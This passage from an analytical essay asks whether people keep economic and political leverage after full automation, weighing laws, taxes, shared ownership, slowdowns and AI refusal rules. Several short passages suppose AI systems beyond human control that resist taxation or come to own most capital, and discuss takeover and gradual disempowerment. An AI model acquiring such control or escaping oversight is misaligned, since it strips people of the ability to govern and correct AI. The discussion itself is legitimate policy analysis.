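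Employees' leverage also does not always favor the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose legal duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Whether or not the board was right to fire him, the staff overruled an arrangement meant to put the public ahead of the business.

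Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He suggests they publicly promise not to build private stocks of military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Such promises would make violations easier to recognize, but someone outside the company would still need the power to punish them.

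### A law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a news site, reported in November 2026 that the law will require developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a little over five minutes for one with $100 billion in annual revenue.

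A company could afford to break the law if the fine were its only concern. Today it would also risk lawsuits, angry customers and tougher legislation. The legislature could also repeal the law, Congress could override it, or officials could neglect to enforce it. They might do this to attract data centers or campaign donations, or because they feared falling behind China.

The law works mainly by making information public. Amodei says Anthropic favored transparency rules at first because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Detailed rules written early could have been a burden without preventing the worst dangers. But information protects the public only if voters, journalists or legislators can act on it.

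New York's politicians now have reasons to listen to the public. Politicians need votes, much of the state's revenue comes from taxes on people's income, and many other industries can lobby against the AI companies. Carvalho expects that if AI companies had to make up for lost income tax, they would gain a say in what the government pays for. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing has already concentrated capital and increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the industry they regulate.

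A law would probably still last longer than a company policy. Managers can change a policy in private, but legislators have to repeal a law in public, where opponents can organize and voters may punish them at the next election. After full automation, a law is more likely to weaken than to be repealed, as its fines shrink relative to company revenue and nobody updates its definitions.

### An agreement to slow down

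Developers or governments could agree to build more powerful AI slowly, so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up, but any of them could secretly break the agreement by going faster. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year if both keep the agreement and 4 a year if both race. A developer that cheats earns 30 a year until the other notices, and then both race. If each developer values a year's earnings 10 percent less than the previous year's, keeping the agreement is worth 100 in total to each.

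| What happens | Value to the cheater |
|---|---|
| The other notices after one year | 66 |
| The other notices after two years | 89 |
| The other notices after three years | 110 |
| The cheater gains a permanent lead | 300 |

The agreement holds if each developer expects the other to discover cheating within two years. Davidson thinks such coordination should be fairly easy, because it would involve few parties dealing with one another repeatedly, and trustworthy AI could help them. Amodei is more worried about the last row. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader might pull further ahead until nobody could catch up. Even ordinary differences in growth add up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by the end.

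Automation would leave fewer employees who could report a secret project. But the project would still need chips, which Amodei calls the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, as well as buildings and electricity that inspectors could look for. Parties to an agreement mainly fear one another, and that fear does not depend on labor. An agreement among rivals could therefore survive full automation better than a company's own rules.

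An agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI might not keep serving the public. Companies that can agree on pace can also agree on prices, and collusion is one of the things that would make the concentrated AI industry Carvalho describes so powerful. He argues that slowing the technology would be unwise and nearly impossible, and he would rather use antitrust law, whose original purpose in the United States was partly political. Senator John Sherman defended the 1890 Sherman Act by comparing the head of a monopoly to a king. Enforcing competition conflicts with allowing developers to coordinate on safety, so a government would have to supervise any such agreement closely.

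Agreements between governments have a similar weakness. Amodei points out that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people. The governments might keep a treaty for decades while their citizens had no influence over its terms.

### How quickly leverage could disappear

Workers could keep most of their leverage until automation was nearly complete. Korinek and Suh's formula, used earlier to show how wages might rise and then collapse, also gives the fall in output if half of all workers went on strike. As before, the figures assume ten times as much machinery as labor.

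| Tasks machines can do | Output lost in the strike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 88% | 36% |
| 91% | 19% |
| 96% or more | 5% |

The cost of a strike barely changes while machines take over the first four fifths of tasks, then falls by nine tenths. If AI took over five percentage points of tasks a year, that drop would take a little more than three years. The RAISE Act, a modest law, takes effect about a year and a half after New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. People who waited until strikes stopped working to ask for new protections would probably be too late.

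Real economies would change less evenly. Accountants and programmers could lose their leverage long before nurses and electricians, and those who still had it might not use it to help the others. The formula also measures only the damage a strike could do. Workers would still have to organize one, which is harder if half of them fear for their jobs.

Because of the commitment problem, it also matters what people ask for while they still have leverage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that money alone may not help for long. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) lists more durable concessions, such as the vote, constitutional social rights and welfare programs that pay out automatically in a recession.

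Delay could also make inequality harder to reverse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tested the same redistributive tax at progressively later start dates and found that each further delay raised final inequality by more than the last. The sizes of these effects are only illustrative, because the simulation uses assumed rather than estimated profit margins for AI suppliers. Carvalho's political reason to start soon is that people are more willing to accept fair rules before they know who will win.

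Davidson thinks people can mostly leave gradual disempowerment until later. Unlike a coup or an AI takeover, it would happen slowly enough for people to study it as it developed, and they would have better AI to help them. This would be a good reason to wait if the hard part were noticing the problem, but the table suggests that people might notice in time and still have only a few years in which their objections gave them much leverage.

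But rules written today may fit future AI badly, which is one side of the Collingridge dilemma. Arrangements that settle who decides, such as voting rights or an inspector's right to enter a data center, should hold up better than rules about technical details.

### Reasons the arrangements might last anyway

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers fears of political disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Rich democracies, for example, give retired people pensions and health care even though few employers need their work, partly because retired people vote in large numbers. But most workers expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, so they have their own reasons to pay for this support. The owners of machines would not expect to live on unemployment benefits one day, so they would have less reason to pay for them.

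Institutions can also outlast the economic conditions that produced them. British landowners lost their economic dominance well before they lost control of Parliament, and they kept their property even longer. Courts could protect ordinary people's shares and homes in the same way, but they would also protect the largest fortunes. Landowners had the further advantage that the industrialists who replaced them wanted secure property rights too.

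If AI companies, generals, politicians and older industries compete for power, some of them may want elections and independent courts as protection against the rest. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries, although he fears that AI could give the most powerful people a common interest in doing without elections. Rivalry among elites can also preserve a constitution without democracy. In Venice, noble families shared power through elections and lotteries for five centuries and kept any one of them from becoming a monarch, but nobody outside those families had a vote.

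AI that does what people want could strengthen institutions. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests, which would help because voters have little time to watch what governments do. He adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so it might be better to hand many decisions to well-aligned AI. Such systems could make a large difference if people could trust them. But a few companies would train most of them, and a citizen who relied on an AI adviser to judge those companies would need some other way to check the adviser.

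The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to measure implicit alignment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies whether conversations with a chatbot leave individual users with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own, which is easier to observe. It treats gradual disempowerment as a separate, more permanent and structural problem. The two could be connected, for example if teams of people and AI outcompeted everyone else while producing work that poorly reflected the people's values. But even someone who used AI with perfect judgment could live under a government that no longer needed him.

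Researchers could track how much government revenue comes from wages, how many people a government needs to enforce an unpopular order, and how often policy follows what most voters want. Carvalho proposes measuring how much of the economy each person controls, because market shares can miss this control. In his example, someone buys 51 percent of a company, which buys 51 percent of ten others, each of which does the same again. That person controls businesses worth $300 billion with a claim to about 30 percent of their profits. Good figures for all of these measures would make the argument easier to test, but the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests they would not show how rulers will behave.

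## What could replace the leverage that labor gave?

People who work for a living get an income from their work and some influence from being able to stop working. If AI made their work unnecessary, they would need another source of both. Several proposals could give people more income than they earn now. It is much harder to design one that would keep working if the people who control AI wanted to end it.

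### Living on property

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but still make most people much richer. People would live on investments, rent and government payments instead of wages. Qatar already works a little like this, with migrants making up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens able to retire at 50 on pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making automation sound attractive.

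The table shows how much property a person would need to own to replace a wage of $60,000 a year, close to what a typical full-time American worker earns.

| Yearly return after inflation | Property needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | $2,000,000 |
| 5% | $1,200,000 |
| 10% | $600,000 |
| 25% | $240,000 |

The last row shows the return on machines in the simplest model of full automation, where each unit of machinery produces 0.3 units of output a year and 5 percent of the machinery wears out. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $424,000 of capital per worker. If workers owned equal shares of it, each would get about $21,000 a year at a return of 5 percent and $106,000 at 25 percent. Automation could therefore make property a good substitute for wages if people owned enough of it.

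Most people own very little. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. An average household in the poorer half owns about a fiftieth as much stock as the national average. If income from stocks rose tenfold, that household would still get a fifth of what the average household gets from stocks today.

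Even careful savers could fall behind, because ordinary investors cannot easily buy shares in private companies, where much of the growth may happen. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Suppose ordinary savings grow by 20 percent a year while total wealth grows by 30 percent. After twenty years the savers have 38 times as much money, but their share of total wealth has fallen by four fifths. They could live very well and still have little influence over what companies do.

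Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a stronger objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, to end up owning most capital because they would understand new kinds of business better than human investors. For this to happen, AI systems would have to be able to own capital or control it in practice, which governments could try to prevent.

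Property also depends on courts and police to enforce it. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubts that governments or AI systems would respect today's property claims indefinitely once the owners had no other power. British landowners kept their wealth partly by moving it into shares, and the law protected shareholders. South Korean landowners in 1949 lost much of their land because the government redistributed it. A person living on an index fund after full automation could end up in either position.

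### Would voters keep the payments coming?

People without property would depend on government payments. Barnett and his co-authors calculate that if output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost $40 trillion, or around 13.5 percent of an economy ten times today's size. American governments already collect about a quarter of output in taxes, so the amount is plausible. But much of that revenue comes from taxes on wages, which would be a small part of the economy after full automation.

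Barnett and colleagues expect the payments to last because countries have spent more on welfare as they have grown richer. Social spending in developed countries rose from less than 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They also point out that rich people would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could control politics. This is a good argument that wealth alone does not give the rich everything they want. But the evidence comes from countries that needed their workers, so it doesn't show what would happen in countries that no longer did.

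Their comparison with child labor has the same problem. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and society came to see childhood as a time for school and play. But children had parents who wanted to support them, and governments and employers expected them to become useful workers later. The owners of AI would have neither of these reasons to support unemployed adults.

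Mowshowitz notes that government payments to people without leverage become charity. He also expects these payments to cost very little compared with total wealth, so a few generous owners might be enough to fund them. People who relied on that generosity could become rich, but they would have no way to demand the payments.

### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital to limit the inequality they expect from full automation. In one way it should be easier to impose than today's taxes, because the government would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep much of their pay.

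The tax would also slow growth more than a similar tax does now. Suppose it led owners to invest 25 percent of output instead of 30 percent. In the simple automated economy described above, growth would fall from 4 percent a year to 2.5 percent, and after fifty years output would be less than half what it would have been. In an economy that still needed a fixed number of workers, the same fall in investment would reduce output by at most 11 percent. Trammell and Patel think the slower growth would be worth accepting if people want to limit inequality.

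Some economists would rather tax what people spend. Tom Holden objects that inequality matters mainly in consumption and that taking capital reduces investment. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in this kind of economy. But it would let people who saved nearly everything own a growing share of the world's machines. The choice between the taxes therefore depends partly on whether the goal is only to give people an income or also to keep economic power from concentrating.

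Taxes on capital are hard to enforce because capital can move. If returns are 5 percent and an investor sends all new money to a country with lower taxes, he will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. If returns are 100 percent, it takes a year at most. After full automation, companies could also build factories in places with few people or little education.

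Rich countries can punish tax havens today because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

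Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but they doubt that taxing land and other natural resources would be enough to limit inequality, because those resources earn only about 5 percent of income. Such taxes could still raise a lot of money. If full automation multiplied output by a hundred and the 5 percent share held, natural resources would earn five times what the entire economy produces now.

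None of these taxes would last without a government that answers to the public. Trammell and Patel think the public could still hold government to account, because power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production. They compare this to exercise, which people once got through physical work and now get at the gym. Kulveit replied that weapons that mainly hurt people would not threaten a government that ran on machines, and that rulers who feared their citizens would have a reason to keep the population small. His objection seems right. Fanatics could also threaten mass harm as easily as people with reasonable demands could.

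### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends different taxes at different stages. As long as people buy most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on AI services sold to households. They would generally avoid taxing the chips and robots that businesses use, since this would discourage investment.

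Later, AI systems might produce most output and use most of it for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because a government that takes more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. If 100 units of AI capital grew to 120 in a year, a 4 percent tax would give people 4.8 units and leave 115.2 to keep growing.

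Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow anyone to tax them or their owners. He is less worried if people stay in control, because countries already tax dividends and profits, he thinks partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. He would spend some of the tax revenue on encouraging work that people find meaningful, which might be better for them than a basic income. But a job that exists only because of a subsidy gives the worker no more leverage than a basic income would.

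*Position* proposes a token tax, a charge on the units of text and other data that AI models process. With a 10 percent tax, a household that bought $100 of AI use would pay $10 more. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud computing companies could check the amounts, because they run the models for many developers. The paper urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

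Falling prices could erode the revenue from this tax. If the cost of a given AI service keeps falling 13-fold a year, the same household would pay only about 77 cents in tax on the same use a year later. It would probably use more AI, but revenue might still fall behind the rest of the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect software to become plentiful and chips and robots to stay scarce, so most income would go to the owners of the hardware, and a tax on AI services would do little about inequality in the long run.

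They prefer universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital. People could not sell or accumulate these shares, because the shares would otherwise end up with a few owners again. The payments would rise automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income needs a rule to keep up. Suppose a government pays everyone $20,000 a year in an economy that produces $90,000 per person. If output per person grows by 20 percent a year and the payment stays the same, its share of output falls from 22 percent to 0.6 percent in twenty years without anyone voting to cut it.

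Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan in which governments limit the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and divide the revenue among citizens. Companies would pay before building anything, which would make the charge harder to evade than a tax on profits.

Shared ownership would probably survive a change of government better than a tax rate, since taking someone's shares looks more like theft than lowering a benefit does. But somebody would have to manage the fund and vote its shares. Norway's oil fund works well partly because its managers answer to a government that voters can remove. Growiec and colleagues assume that people keep control of AI, but warn that capital owners would have a reason to lobby against a basic income that keeps up with output.

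### Giving people their own AI

Drago and Laine would spread AI itself, so that people could use it to do things for themselves instead of depending on whoever controls it. OpenAI supports at least part of this aim, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few."

Subscribers to an AI service don't control it, and they can lose access if the company closes their account or raises the price. Someone who owns a computer and a copy of a model can keep running it even if the company that made it objects.

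Ownership of this kind would not provide much income by itself. Once competition has pushed an AI worker's pay down to its costs, as in the earlier calculation, the owner of its $15,000 of hardware keeps only the interest, about $750 a year. Replacing a $60,000 wage would take eighty such workers, whose hardware would cost $1.2 million, the same amount as in the table above. Giving everyone a model without hardware would provide even less income.

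The political benefits could be larger. People with their own AI systems could check official claims, find others who agree with them, and bring lawsuits they could not otherwise afford. A government would find it hard to seize millions of privately owned computers. But a government with a thousand times as much computing power would still have the advantage, and spreading very capable AI would also help people who wanted to build weapons. The case for giving everyone a copy that nobody can switch off gets weaker as the models become more dangerous.

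### Keeping people in essential jobs

A law could reserve certain work for people even after AI could do it. The cost would depend on how much work the law covered. Suppose AI adds 99 times as much labor as all human workers provide and can do every task equally well. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, that workers can move to whatever tasks the law reserves, and that output and wages are both 1 before AI arrives.

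| Tasks reserved for people | Output | Average wage | Output lost if half of workers strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 98 | 8 | 10% |
| 5% | 69 | 40 | 40% |
| 10% | 31 | 28 | 49% |
| 25% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Reserving 2 percent of tasks barely reduces output. Reserving 5 percent cuts output by 31 percent but raises wages to forty times what they would be without the rule. Beyond that, both output and wages fall. The exact figures depend on the elasticity, which nobody knows, and real workers could not all become judges or nurses. Still, the example suggests that a modest amount of protected work could give people high wages with a bearable loss of output.

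The leverage in the last column is weaker than it looks. Workers in 1900 could stop a factory because their employer had no substitute for them. Under this law, AI would be able to do the work, and the government could end a strike by allowing it to. Companies would also have a strong reason to campaign against the law, because 31 percent of a huge economy is a lot of money.

Reserving a few politically important roles for people might therefore be more useful than reserving many ordinary ones. Soldiers, police officers, election officials and judges make up a small part of the economy, so keeping people in those roles would reduce output very little. They could refuse an illegal order even if nobody needed their economic output. But a ruler planning to seize power would try to replace them first, so other people would need the ability and courage to defend the law that reserved these roles.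 If rival countries used faster machine soldiers, keeping human soldiers would also harm security more than output.

### Models that refuse to help seize power

AI systems could also refuse such orders themselves. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that people who seize power have traditionally needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," like a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, a comparison quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the California Law Review.

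AI systems that refuse some orders could restore some of the leverage that automation takes away. A general whose drones will not attack a parliament is in a similar position to the Soviet commanders in 1991 whose troops would not storm one. The refusals would also reduce output very little, since they affect only a few kinds of request.

But a thousand copies of the same model, unlike a thousand soldiers, will mostly make the same decision. If someone found a way to persuade or retrain one copy, it would probably work on all of them. A planner could also divide an operation into tasks that look harmless on their own, as human conspirators have long done.

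Anthropic trains Claude, so its managers could train a version that did not refuse. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. This is sensible because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model has the right values, and a model that resisted all correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But the rule also means that Claude's refusal cannot protect the public if Anthropic is determined to change its policy. Anthropic also says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution.

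Lawfare, a website about law and national security, makes a similar criticism of the name. A political constitution protects people by limiting the power of their rulers. Anthropic's document is not meant to limit the company in this way.

OpenAI revised the rules for its models in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes them around five values: faithfulness to human intent (which OpenAI describes as the foundation), minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets. Developers can direct the models within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the developers' limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar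 to the old one in philosophy and practice.

A model that faithfully follows people's intentions protects the public only if the people directing it want the public protected. One of OpenAI's supporting values is human agency, which it describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value might lead a model to refuse some requests that would take power from others. But OpenAI sets these limits and can change them, as Anthropic can for its own models.

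Others could also change a model. A government might order a company to train a version for its army, a thief could steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and retrain it, and anyone can retrain a model whose developer has published its weights. Refusal would be a stronger protection if outside inspectors could confirm which model an army or ministry was running and how its developer had trained it. Those inspectors would need the kind of independence that the rest of this protection is meant to preserve.

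### Slowing automation

Slowing automation would let workers keep their leverage for longer. In the earlier example based on Korinek and Suh's model, strikes lost most of their force in a little over three years, which could pass without an American presidential election. If automation went half as fast, this would take more than six years, a period that always includes at least one such election.

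If the economy would otherwise have grown by 18 percent a year, a three-year delay would leave output about 39 percent lower. The harm could be greater for people who need a medicine that AI would have helped discover.

The best-known proposals of November 2026 were mainly about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If full automation were six model generations away, these waits would delay it by 12 to 18 months. That would give workers some time, but less than halving the speed of automation would. Evaluators inside the companies might help more, because they could notice if managers were training a model to obey orders it should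 refuse.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One company cannot delay progress much while its competitors and its own smaller experiments continue.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The concern is reasonable, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller rivals out, and fewer AI companies would mean more concentrated power. Others want to go much further. Reason reported in November that Representative Greg Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban would give the public more time if it worked, but the United States would need other countries,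 above all China, to join it.

Governments could also steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, for example by taxing robots. Korinek and Lockwood note that such taxes work best early, because raising workers' productivity does little good once their labor is no longer worth much. Trammell and Patel think it would be hopeless to keep labor a bottleneck forever, because as long as wages kept rising with the economy, so would the reward for building machines that could replace workers.
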